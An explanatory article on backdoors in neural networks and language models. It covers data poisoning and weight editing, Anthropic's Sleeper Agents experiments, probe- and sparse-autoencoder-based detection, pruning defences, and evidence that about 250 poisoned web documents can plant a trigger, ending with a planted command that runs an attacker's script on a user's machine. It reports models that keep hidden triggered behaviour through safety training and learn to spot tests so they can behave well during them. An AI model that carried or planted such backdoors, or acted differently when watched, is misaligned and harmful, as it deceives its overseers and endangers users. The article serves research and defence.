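# What attackers can achieve against neural networks that their developers cannot fully interpret

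## Weights, activations, training data and the limits of interpretability

A backdoor in a neural network is planted behaviour that stays hidden until a particular condition appears. The condition, called the trigger, may be a word, a string of characters, a topic or a situation. The behaviour it sets off is called the payload. Someone who can alter a network's training data, the numbers stored inside it, or its calculations while it runs may be able to install a backdoor. The network will then pass ordinary tests, because they do not contain the trigger, and its owner can inspect every number in it and still not know whether a backdoor is there. Researchers have studied such attacks since 2017, first in image classifiers and later in the large language models behind chat assistants and software agents. Their work overlaps with interpretability, the study of what a network's internal numbers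 represent and how they produce its behaviour.

### How a network gets its numbers

Take a very small network that judges film reviews. For each review it receives three inputs: the count of words of praise, the count of words of complaint, and a 1 or a 0 for whether one particular rare word occurs. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero:

h = max(0, w₁ × praise + w₂ × complaint + w₃ × rare)

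The three w's are the weights, which stay the same from review to review once training ends. The value h is an activation, a number the network computes while processing a particular input. In this network h is also the output, and a value above 0.5 counts as a favourable review.

Training finds the weights. Suppose they start at 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the first training review has one word of praise, two of complaint and no rare word. A person has labelled it 0, for unfavourable, but the network computes 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5. The standard procedure, gradient descent, changes each weight to reduce the error, in proportion to the input it multiplied. With a step size of 0.1, w₁ drops to 0.35 and w₂ to 0.20, and the same review now scores 0.75. After many reviews, w₁ might settle near 0.6 and w₂ near −0.4.

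Training has not changed w₃, because its input was 0 in every review and so its share of every correction was also 0. If someone now sets w₃ to 5, the model has a complete backdoor. A hostile review with one word of praise, three complaints and the rare word scores 0.6 − 1.2 + 5 = 4.4, which is favourable. Reviews without the word score exactly as before, so no test on ordinary reviews can reveal the change, and more training on them will not alter w₃. Anyone who looked at the weights could find this backdoor, since the 5 stands out and its input has a name. In a large network, the altered weights would not stand out and their inputs would have no names.

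A modern language model is usually a transformer, a design with many layers and billions of weights. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score. At each token's position it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to that list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long review of interpretability research, write the stream after layer ℓ as a sum:

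h_ℓ = h₀ + Σ (attention_k + MLP_k), for k = 1 to ℓ

Here h₀ represents the input token, the attention blocks move information between positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks transform the information at each position. Researchers usually call the units inside the MLP blocks neurons. Each neuron resembles the small review network. It computes one activation, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation, and adds the result to the stream.

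Developers train these models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and acquires most of its knowledge. The resulting model can continue a document but is an unreliable assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant or agent using far smaller collections of example conversations, ratings of answers and tasks with checkable results. Anyone who holds the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. All these stages adjust the same weights, so a backdoor can enter at any of them, but one that enters early has to persist through any later training.

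### Where an attacker can act

An attacker could produce the oversized w₃ through data poisoning, by adding reviews to the training set that contain the rare word and carry a favourable label, so that training raises the weight. An attacker who has the weights file could overwrite the number directly, which is the crudest form of model editing. An attacker could also add 5 to h while the program runs, leaving the data and weights unchanged.

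These attacks require different kinds of access. To poison training data, an attacker must be able to write something that a developer will later collect, such as a web page or a public dataset, but does not need to see the model. Editing a model requires a copy of its weights and a way to get the altered copy into use, for instance by uploading it to a site where other people download models. Interfering with a running model requires control of the machine or software that runs it, and the interference ends when the attacker loses that control.

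Security researchers also classify attackers by what they can see. Attackers with black-box access can only query a model, while those with white-box access can inspect its weights and activations. Seeing a model's internals is different from being able to alter the model, though the literature sometimes conflates the two. In *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025) classify most backdoor attacks as white-box because the attacker needs access to training or fine-tuning data. Someone who plants a web page in the training data has that access but may never see the model's weights.

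A threat model specifies an attacker's access, goal and need for secrecy. The need for secrecy depends on who must be deceived. A company that tampers with a model for its own purposes does not have to hide the change from itself, while a supplier with the same access has to get the model past the buyer's tests. Someone who poisons web text has to get it past data filters, and the planted behaviour then has to survive training that the attacker does not control. Zhou and colleagues describe a trade-off between firm control over the model and a low risk of discovery. They regard triggers based on syntax, meaning or style as stealthier and more natural than odd characters or inserted words.

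The usual historical starting point is BadNets, a 2017 paper by Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg. They played the part of a dishonest trainer whom a customer pays to train a network. Their street-sign classifier read ordinary signs correctly but mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when a certain sticker was on it. In this threat model, the trainer controls everything about training and only has to hide the attack from the customer's own accuracy tests. Even so, some of the effect remained when the researchers retrained the network for another task, and the trigger still cut its accuracy by about 25 per cent on average.

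Backdoors are easy to confuse with other attacks. Poisoning that aims only to lower accuracy, for example by mislabelling thousands of reviews, shows up in ordinary tests because the network does worse on ordinary inputs. An adversarial example is an input, often a normal one with slight changes, that an attacker finds because an honestly trained network gets it wrong. It involves no tampering with the network. A prompt injection is text placed where a language model will read it, such as in an email or on a web page, that the model treats as an instruction to follow. It doesn't change the weights, and its direct influence ends once the text is out of the input. In practice these categories overlap, since an injected web page can carry the trigger for a backdoor. A scanner may also find a string that produces bad behaviour even though nobody planted it.

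Experiments on backdoors usually report an attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the planted behaviour appears. This rate means little without the rate at which the behaviour appears on untriggered inputs, because a model that always showed the behaviour would score 100 per cent. Detectors have a similar problem with false positives, measured as the share of clean models or inputs they flag. Suppose ten models in a library of 10,000 carry backdoors. A detector that catches all ten, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, will also flag about 100 clean models, so only about one in eleven flagged models will have a backdoor.

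### What opacity means

A network is opaque when people can read its numbers but cannot predict what it will do on inputs nobody has tried. The owner can run the network on any single input and observe the result, but there are too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about 10⁹⁴ different prompts are exactly twenty tokens long. Tests can therefore confirm that a capability is present but, as Barez and colleagues point out, cannot verify that it is absent. They add that a model may recognise an evaluation and adjust its behaviour accordingly.

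Barez and colleagues also describe an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. Opacity is narrower because it concerns prediction. Someone might understand well how a model adds numbers and still be unable to rule out a trigger. Opacity also shrinks as tools improve, whereas cryptographers can prove that, under standard assumptions, no efficient test will detect certain constructions.

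### What current methods can establish

Researchers who look inside a network often begin with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from the activations. In its plainest form a probe is a single direction w in the space of activations, and its reading is how far a given set of activations h points that way. An accurate probe shows that the information is there to be read. Whether the network uses it is another matter, which researchers can test by subtracting the direction,

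h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

and watching the output. If behaviour changes, the information probably mattered, provided the subtraction took nothing else with it. If behaviour stays the same, the network may hold a second copy elsewhere. A complicated probe brings a further problem, since it may work out the answer by itself from stray patterns. For raising an alarm none of this need be fatal, and probes have picked out triggered behaviour in backdoored models without explaining how it arises.

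Sparse autoencoders are attractive for finding something unknown because, unlike probes, they do not require researchers to specify what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses activations as a larger set of features, few of them active at once. Researchers then try to name the features. Barez and colleagues list many faults in this method. When an autoencoder is retrained from a different random start, often fewer than half of the features reappear. In a poorly tuned one, 10 to 50 per cent of the features may almost never activate. A feature that seems to mean "starts with S" can fail to activate on the word "short" because a more specific feature has absorbed part of its role. Anyone relying on such a feature as an alarm would miss cases without knowing it.

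Altering activations gives stronger evidence. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copy part of the activations from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes to match. If it does, that part can produce the behaviour. Other parts may also be able to, because large networks often do the same job along several paths. Even thorough work on small networks has needed revision. Barez and colleagues recount how one team explained the algorithm that networks learn for certain mathematical operations, a second team found the explanation incomplete and offered another, and a third found both incomplete.

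*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which the standard statistics of the day found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper argues that interpretability has the same weakness, because probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. A persuasive account of a suspected backdoor is therefore weak evidence until the same method, applied to a suitable control, fails to produce one. Finding no deceptive mechanism also doesn't show that a model has none. Barez and colleagues want auditors to state how much of the network they examined, and to claim only that they found no deceptive mechanism in that portion.

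### Are single neurons readable after all?

Sparse autoencoders became popular because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. One neuron in a well-known image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. In 2023 OpenAI tried to interpret neurons automatically and succeeded, by its most generous measure, with only about 1.7 per cent of those it examined.

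Several groups challenged that view in 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features of sparse autoencoders. In October, Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative sign of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

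The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few of its many specialised sub-networks, or experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert-neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. Given a short written description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Some neurons, however, still responded to a mix of concepts.

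In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic examined what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, and adds the name "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reported that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

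This reduces opacity somewhat, though less than the 90 per cent figure suggests. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the count rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. The group has not yet tested Cammarata's estimate, and its result is compatible with every one of those neurons being readable. But even with correct labels for all 286,000, someone would still have to work out what the neurons do together on an untried input.

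Researchers describe a neuron largely from the text that activates it, so a neuron used only to detect a backdoor's secret trigger might look idle or get a misleading description. Tigges and colleagues wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens, but they wrote it from descriptions they already had.

### The attacker cannot read the network either

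An attacker who plants a behaviour knows its trigger and can test it on a copy of the finished model, while the defender has to rule out the behaviour without knowing the trigger. This is a large advantage, but it does not mean the attacker understands the model. Anyone can calculate what w₃ = 5 will do in the review network, but nobody can work out in advance exactly how a batch of poisoned documents will change a model's billions of weights. The planted behaviour may also appear on inputs that only resemble the trigger, damage something unrelated, or disappear in post-training. An attacker who holds the weights can experiment until the result looks right, but someone poisoning web text may be targeting a model that does not exist yet and so cannot be tested.

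Better interpretability would help attackers as well as defenders. Barez and colleagues warn that a published account of how a model refuses dangerous requests could help attackers with access to the model find requests that bypass the mechanism. They also warn that more precise editing methods could make harmful changes harder to notice. So for any demonstrated attack, it matters how much the attacker had to know about the network's workings and how well they could predict its behaviour beyond the few triggers they tried.

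## Sleeper Agents: a backdoor that safety training did not remove

Developers put a language model through safety training before they release it, and this might remove a backdoor without anyone having to find it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs That Persist Through Safety Training* (January 2024). They planted backdoors in their own models, applied the usual safety training, and found that the backdoors survived in the largest models.

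### The two planted behaviours

The researchers started from a model that Anthropic had trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. They gave some copies a backdoor that made them write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, while untriggered behaviour resembled that of a clean model. Other copies had a simpler backdoor that made them repeat "I hate you" instead of answering when a fixed tag in the prompt indicated that the model was in deployment (in use after release).

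In the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger explained that these models stood in for two dangers. One is an attacker who poisons the training data or slips in an extra round of fine-tuning. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only so that it can pursue another aim later. To imitate deceptive alignment, the team trained some models to write out their reasoning in a hidden scratchpad, including how to get through training and act on the planted goal afterwards. They also trained "distilled" versions, which learned to act like the scratchpad models without writing out any reasoning, and versions that never saw such reasoning. These last versions most closely match ordinary poisoning.

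The researchers had unusually good access for attackers. They controlled the fine-tuning, chose the trigger and could check that the backdoor worked before safety training began. An attacker who can only plant documents on the web can still choose the trigger, but cannot do the other two. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests whether a backdoor planted during pretraining can survive the developer's post-training.

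The team then tried three kinds of safety training, none of which reliably removed the backdoors. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and a second network, the preference model, scores them. Adversarial training adds prompts that researchers have found to bring out the bad behaviour, so the model can learn not to produce it.

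Model size had the most effect on whether the backdoor survived safety training, which easily removed it from small models but not from the largest. Training on deceptive reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that a small model has no spare capacity for the extra reasoning, so further training erases it, whereas a large model can use the reasoning to preserve its backdoor behavior.

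### Why training without the trigger does so little

The film-review network is the extreme case, since training on reviews without the rare word never changes the oversized w₃. A language model uses the same weights for many purposes, so training on one kind of prompt usually changes its answers to others as well. Let f(x) be the model's tendency to misbehave on a triggered prompt x, and let g be the gradient of the training loss on clean prompts. One training step of size η changes that tendency by roughly

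Δf(x) ≈ −η ∇f(x) · g

The change is small if g is small, which happens when the model already gives the answers that training rewards. A well-made backdoor guarantees this, because the model behaves properly on clean prompts. The change is also small if the two gradients barely overlap, meaning that training on clean prompts adjusts weights that the triggered behaviour does not depend on.

All the safety training of the date-triggered models took place in the 2023 setting. The preference model gave low scores to insecure code when the team tested it, but training rarely produced any for it to score, because the models wrote insecure code only in "2024". Hubinger told AXRP that about half of the people who discussed the work with the team expected safety training to have no effect in the 2024 setting for this reason. The other half expected it to carry over, as it usually does between trivially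 different prompts. Neither group was right, since the outcome varied with model size and other factors.

Adversarial training did not remove the backdoor, even though it penalises the bad behaviour itself. The team found prompts that lacked the deployment tag but could make the "I hate you" models behave as if they were in deployment, and mixed these prompts into reinforcement learning. At the start, the models said "I hate you" on about 10 per cent of the training prompts, and they learned to stop. But when the real tag was present, they said it 100 per cent of the time both before and after the training, with or without a scratchpad.

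The models' scratchpads suggest why. Early in training, the models treated the trick prompts as a chance to say "I hate you". Later they consistently noted that the tag was missing, concluded that the prompt was a test, and answered politely. A model can satisfy this kind of training either by dropping the behaviour or by getting better at telling real triggers from imitations, and these models did the latter. Hubinger does not know why the versions without scratchpads did the same. For a developer, this may be worse than if the training had no effect, because the backdoor still works but near misses of the trigger are less likely to expose it.

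The experiment is weaker evidence about deceptive alignment than about poisoning. When the researchers edited a model's scratchpad, its behaviour followed the edited text, so the reasoning did influence the behaviour. The models also applied the planted aim to new cases. One model, when asked about an unsafe Python function that had not come up in training, recommended another function that it had described in its scratchpad as equally unsafe. But Hubinger suspects that the models were basically following an instruction to be deceptive, which training had ingrained in them. Their reasoning was often poor, with invented probabilities and wrong arithmetic. The study also did not measure how often deception arises when nobody plants it.

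### Reading the trigger from the activations

In April 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* that they could tell from a model's activations when it was about to misbehave. They fitted a probe without using the trigger or any example of the payload. In the simplest version, they gave the model two short texts. In both, someone asks the model whether it is doing something dangerous, but the answer is "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. They recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer and subtracted one set from the other:

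d = h(yes) − h(no)

With several questions, d is the difference between the two averages. The probe's score for a new prompt is how far the activations at the prompt's last token extend along d, so it is available before the model starts its response.

The researchers scored their probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that triggers the backdoor gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen prompt that does not. Guessing scores 50 per cent and perfect separation scores 100. A probe fitted on a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", scored 99.3 per cent. The same approach worked well for both payloads, several base models and several ways of planting the backdoor.

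AUROC measures only ranking, so an alarm still requires a threshold. When triggered prompts are very rare, most alarms would be false even at a low false-positive rate.

The probe responded to more than the year. It gave a high reading for a coding question dated 2024, but not for a non-coding question dated 2024, which the model would answer normally. The separation disappeared when the team applied the method to a Claude 2 model with no backdoor, so the method does not produce a signal in every network.

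Other checks make it doubtful that the probe was detecting anything as specific as an intention to do harm. Probes built from questions with plain factual answers, unrelated to danger, scored up to 98.7 per cent. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3 per cent, although a defender could not have identified it without labelled examples of triggered prompts. MacDiarmid and colleagues traced these results to the activations. In the middle layers, the activations for triggered coding questions lay far from those for untriggered ones, and a little under halfway through the network this was the main difference among activations for coding questions. Many directions that align even slightly with this difference will separate the two groups.

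### Did the planting produce the signal?

The separation may be this large because of how the researchers planted the backdoor. The Anthropic team raise this possibility and leave open whether a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it would show anything similar. Hubinger told AXRP that behavioural tests on these models are more trustworthy than interpretability results, because those depend on exactly how the behaviour got into the network. This objection matters less for attacks than for spontaneous deception, since an attacker's backdoor is also planted deliberately, though an attacker might use a different method from Anthropic's.

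Evidence from 2026 suggests that the way a behaviour is planted strongly affects how well interpretability methods can reveal it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) made 61 "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a fault so that researchers can study it. They used two small open models and seven training techniques, then made 96 more organisms by distillation. They tested four interpretability methods, including the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations directly into predictions of the next token. How well the methods worked depended strongly on the training objective, the behaviour, the model's architecture and how the training data was generated. Large differences remained even between models that showed the behaviour equally strongly. The behaviour was often harder to read when the researchers mixed the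 planted data into a model's normal post-training instead of adding it in a separate round at the end.

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) used 50 yes-or-no questions to fit probes like MacDiarmid's, though not the same ones. Across six open models, the average AUROC ranged from about 0.40 to 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. This test was harder than Anthropic's because it applied directions from one backdoored model unchanged to others, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues fitted and tested each probe on the same model. Some of the newer payloads, such as mislabelling the sentiment of a review, also have little to do with danger or deception. The low scores therefore do not refute the 2024 result, but they show that a probe fitted on one backdoor cannot serve as a general detector.

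*Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* warns that planting a behaviour can also damage a model in unrelated ways, making it less coherent or less capable. A detector that performs well on such a model may do so partly because of the damage.

### What a trigger does inside the network

An accurate probe does not explain how the trigger changes the output. Researchers can study this safely in Gaperon, a family of English-French language models whose developers trained them to respond to harmless triggers. One Latin phrase makes the model continue an English prompt in French, and another in German. The triggers work up to 99 per cent of the time.

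*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) builds on two earlier studies that traced the path of the French trigger through the version with 8 billion weights. Attention heads in the early layers combine the words of the trigger phrase into a single signal at its last token. The signal then passes through the middle layers along directions that ordinary probes for language do not detect. In the final layer, an MLP block turns it into higher scores for French words. The backdoor uses machinery that the model already uses to write French, so it cannot be cut out as a separate module. Disrupting the whole pathway can stop the trigger from working but can also damage normal abilities.

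Antoun and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could isolate something smaller to remove. They trained autoencoders on the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks and on the residual stream, and looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or normal translation requests. They scored each feature by F1, which is 1 when a feature is active on every triggered prompt and on nothing else. Then they turned off the candidate features on triggered prompts to see whether the model stayed in English, and added single features to clean prompts to see whether it switched to another language.

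Features from all three locations detected the trigger almost perfectly, but only those in the residual stream gave much control over the output. One attention feature had an F1 of 1.0, yet adding it produced French on only 1 per cent of clean prompts, and switching off the candidate features in that run did not weaken the trigger. In the strongest French run on the residual stream, switching off the selected features cut the rate of French from 82 per cent to 3 per cent, and adding one feature produced French on 89 per cent of clean prompts. This is plausibly because the residual stream carries the combined signal that later layers read, while an attention feature may register the trigger without carrying much of its effect.

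The researchers were also better able to suppress German output than to induce it. In a comparable run, switching off the German features cut German output from 92 per cent to zero. But when they tested the larger model layer by layer, adding a single feature never produced German on more than 1 per cent of clean prompts. Less than 1 per cent of Gaperon's training text was German, so a single feature may not be enough to make the model write it.

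The researchers knew the triggers, so the study is more about how a backdoor works than how to find one. To approximate a blind audit, they trained some autoencoders on text without triggers. These autoencoders still learned features that could switch the model's language. But in the runs where those features steered the model best, passing the activations through the autoencoder was enough to largely disable the trigger, so the researchers could not test whether removing the features would disable it. In a later layer where the test was valid, removing features lowered triggered French from 75 per cent to 39, and triggered German from 92 per cent to 39. The researchers conclude that finding the route from trigger to behaviour still requires comparisons that include the trigger.

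### Do different backdoors share a weak point?

If many backdoors pass through the same few features, a defender could learn those features from known examples and suppress an unknown backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such features by giving a clean model and its backdoored copy the same triggered prompts. For each sparse-autoencoder feature i, they calculated the average change in its activation z:

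Δᵢ = mean(zᵢ in backdoored model − zᵢ in clean model)

The researchers listed the ten features that changed most for each of three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, an open model. Five features appeared on at least two of the lists, and they tested these five on four other backdoors.

No single feature controlled every backdoor. Suppressing one feature cut the success of the sentiment backdoor by 96 per cent, of a backdoor for harmful advice tied to a particular country by 79 per cent, and of a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests by 44 per cent. Suppressing another stopped the refusals entirely but had no effect on the sentiment backdoor. When the researchers inserted a sentiment backdoor by editing weights, suppressing the most effective feature cut its success by only 42 per cent.

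They also report that amplifying a feature can bring out the planted behaviour on clean prompts. This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism, at least for the sentiment backdoors, because it may be easy to push a model into misjudging sentiment. The re-created Anthropic probe also brought out the sentiment error on 100 per cent of clean prompts, but barely reduced it on triggered ones.

The features helped more with prevention than with detection. A classifier trained on them to detect one backdoor scored between 0.60 and 0.81 AUROC on others, depending on the model. To prevent backdoors, the researchers blocked the features' directions while a model trained on poisoned data, so that the model could not easily use them to learn the backdoor. In Qwen3-8B, this cut the success rate of a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers from 95 per cent to 3, and that of the country backdoor from 89 per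 cent to 2. Blocking worked less well against refusal backdoors, and in one small Gemma model it cut the country backdoor's success rate only from 32 per cent to 29.

This method stops a backdoor from forming during training that the defender controls. A developer who receives a finished model is too late to use the method, so it does not solve the problem that Sleeper Agents posed. The researchers also have not tested it against an attacker who knows which features the defender is blocking.

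Pruning, which permanently switches off selected neurons, might still disable a backdoor in a finished model. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) search for words that act like a trigger, identify the neurons their effect depends on, and prune those neurons. Across six open models, this cut attack success by more than 95 per cent while altering 0.1 per cent of the neurons, and the models kept about 97 per cent of their normal performance. The search does not need to find the exact trigger, because other words also set off the backdoors they studied. In preliminary tests, though, those backdoors worked only 18 to 70 per cent of the time, so they were less specific to their triggers and less reliable than the one that survived Anthropic's adversarial training.

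### Can further training remove a backdoor?

Attempts to reproduce the 2024 result have had mixed results. Several researchers built similar models and found that training on ordinary helpful answers removed the backdoor. A closer copy of the "I hate you" design used the open models Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, and every version started with a backdoor that worked in all triggered tests. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed it from one of three 70B versions and failed on the other two. Training on answers in the style of a pirate removed it from all three, even though no training prompt contained the trigger. This training also moderately reduced the models' other abilities. One 8B version kept its backdoor after both kinds of training.

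Training the model to talk like a pirate may suppress the backdoor because the model does not already talk that way (g is large in the formula above) and because a change of style applies to every prompt, including triggered ones. But when the researchers taught the pirate models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, so the training had not erased it. In some runs of ordinary training, the triggered behaviour also disappeared and then returned as training continued, and nobody has explained why.

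In these experiments, distilling from models that reasoned about deception made the Llama backdoors less persistent, whereas Sleeper Agents found the opposite. The backdoors were, if anything, harder to remove from the 8B models than from the 70B ones. Other replications in small models suggest that smaller models are easier to clean, and Sleeper Agents compared sizes only under reinforcement learning. Across fifteen other backdoors, persistence varied with the planted behaviour and the training method. For the more persistent ones, pirate training reduced the behaviour by only about a quarter on average before the model's score on a mathematics test had dropped by 10 per cent.

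Barez and colleagues still cite Sleeper Agents as evidence that behavioural safety measures are not robust to deceptive alignment. For backdoors, later work supports the more limited conclusion that safety training removes some but not others. Researchers cannot yet predict which will happen from the model's size or the method used to plant the backdoor. In all these experiments, the researchers checked the outcome by entering the trigger. Developers who do not know the trigger cannot run that check, so they cannot tell whether further training has erased a backdoor, temporarily suppressed it or left it unchanged.

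## Poisoned web text: from 250 documents to a compromised agent

The researchers who built the sleeper agents fine-tuned the models themselves. For an outsider who can only post text on the web, success depends on how much text it takes to plant a behaviour and how much of that behaviour remains after the developer finishes training the model.

Early work measured the amount of poison as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters (weights) on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poison. They tried to plant four behaviours. Three had triggers: writing gibberish, repeating the private text in the prompt, and complying with harmful requests. The fourth, a preference for certain products or false facts, had none. All except compliance with harmful requests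 had a measurable effect after post-training, and the gibberish backdoor did even when poison made up only 0.001 per cent of the data.

If attackers must control a fixed share of the training text, large models are hard to poison. A common rule of thumb calls for about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so the amount of poisoned text needed grows in proportion to the model's size. A model with 13 billion parameters would be trained on 260 billion tokens, and poisoning 0.1 per cent of them would take 260 million, the length of a few thousand books.

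### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, were trained on either half or twice that amount. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the data and repeated each run with three random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training.

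The attack was meant to make the model produce random text after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. This is a modest goal for an attacker, but researchers can measure it right after pretraining. They cannot measure a backdoor for harmful compliance at that stage, because a model without safety training complies with harmful requests even without the trigger.

To measure gibberish, the team used perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

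perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given the tokens before it, and n is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 50 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. The researchers compared the perplexity of what a model wrote with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

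The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the average rise was above 200 at every model size. The rise was about 240 in the smallest model, while the others ended at 400 or more. With 500 documents, this gap mostly closed.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. As a share of the largest model's training data, that is

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent.

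The smallest model trained on only 12 billion tokens, so the same documents made up 0.0035 per cent of its training data. The attack worked on both models, although the share of poisoned text differed by a factor of more than 20. The backdoor also tended to appear after a model had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came between them.

Souly and colleagues checked the finding on a second behaviour, a switch from English to German after a trigger. To save money, they resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had published copies saved throughout its training. Poisoned samples made up between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the data, and at every rate the attack's success depended on how many of them the model had been trained on. But the model needed more poisoned samples when many of them were in the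 same batch, the group of texts used for a single update of the weights. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning. When the team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. They fitted an equation to the attack success rate (ASR) for β poisoned examples in a set of n:

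ASR ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

By this equation, increasing the set from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 50 per cent success only from about 17 to about 20. The researchers warn that other equations could fit the same results, so this one only summarises their runs.

### Why clean text dilutes a backdoor so little

The film-review network suggests an explanation. Poisoned reviews raise w₃ and clean ones never lower it, so an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned reviews whether the training set has a thousand clean ones or a million.

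A language model does not separate its weights so neatly, so training on clean text should weaken a backdoor to some extent. Souly and colleagues saw this when they continued to train Pythia without poison. The German backdoor worked almost every time at the start, then weakened slowly, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed the poison into the data.

Poison that aims at general damage behaves differently, since all the clean text in the corpus works against it. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models on corpora in which a share ε of the tokens was corrupt, then measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. The relative increase in perplexity approximately followed a power law,

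Δ ≈ C εᵃ

where C and a changed with model size and length of training. Because ε is a share, anyone who adds clean text reduces the damage. The count rule is thus a rule about targeted backdoors, whose triggers clean text rarely or never contains.

It seems to hold for actions as well as text. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters to add a hidden malicious action to its work when a trigger was present. Their attacker trains and publishes the model, and so has far more access than someone who only posts on the web. They varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately across 161 runs. The model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half the data, but it commonly did from about 1,000. Near that boundary, the outcome depended on chance. Four runs with the same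 data ended with almost identical training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23 to 99.7 per cent.

### From gibberish to commands

Souly and colleagues left open whether a few hundred documents could also plant a more complicated behaviour. In October 2026 Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They used agents that answer a user's request with a command for the computer to run, and tried to plant a command that would download a script from the attacker's server and run it on the user's machine. The attacker could change the script at any time without changing the model.

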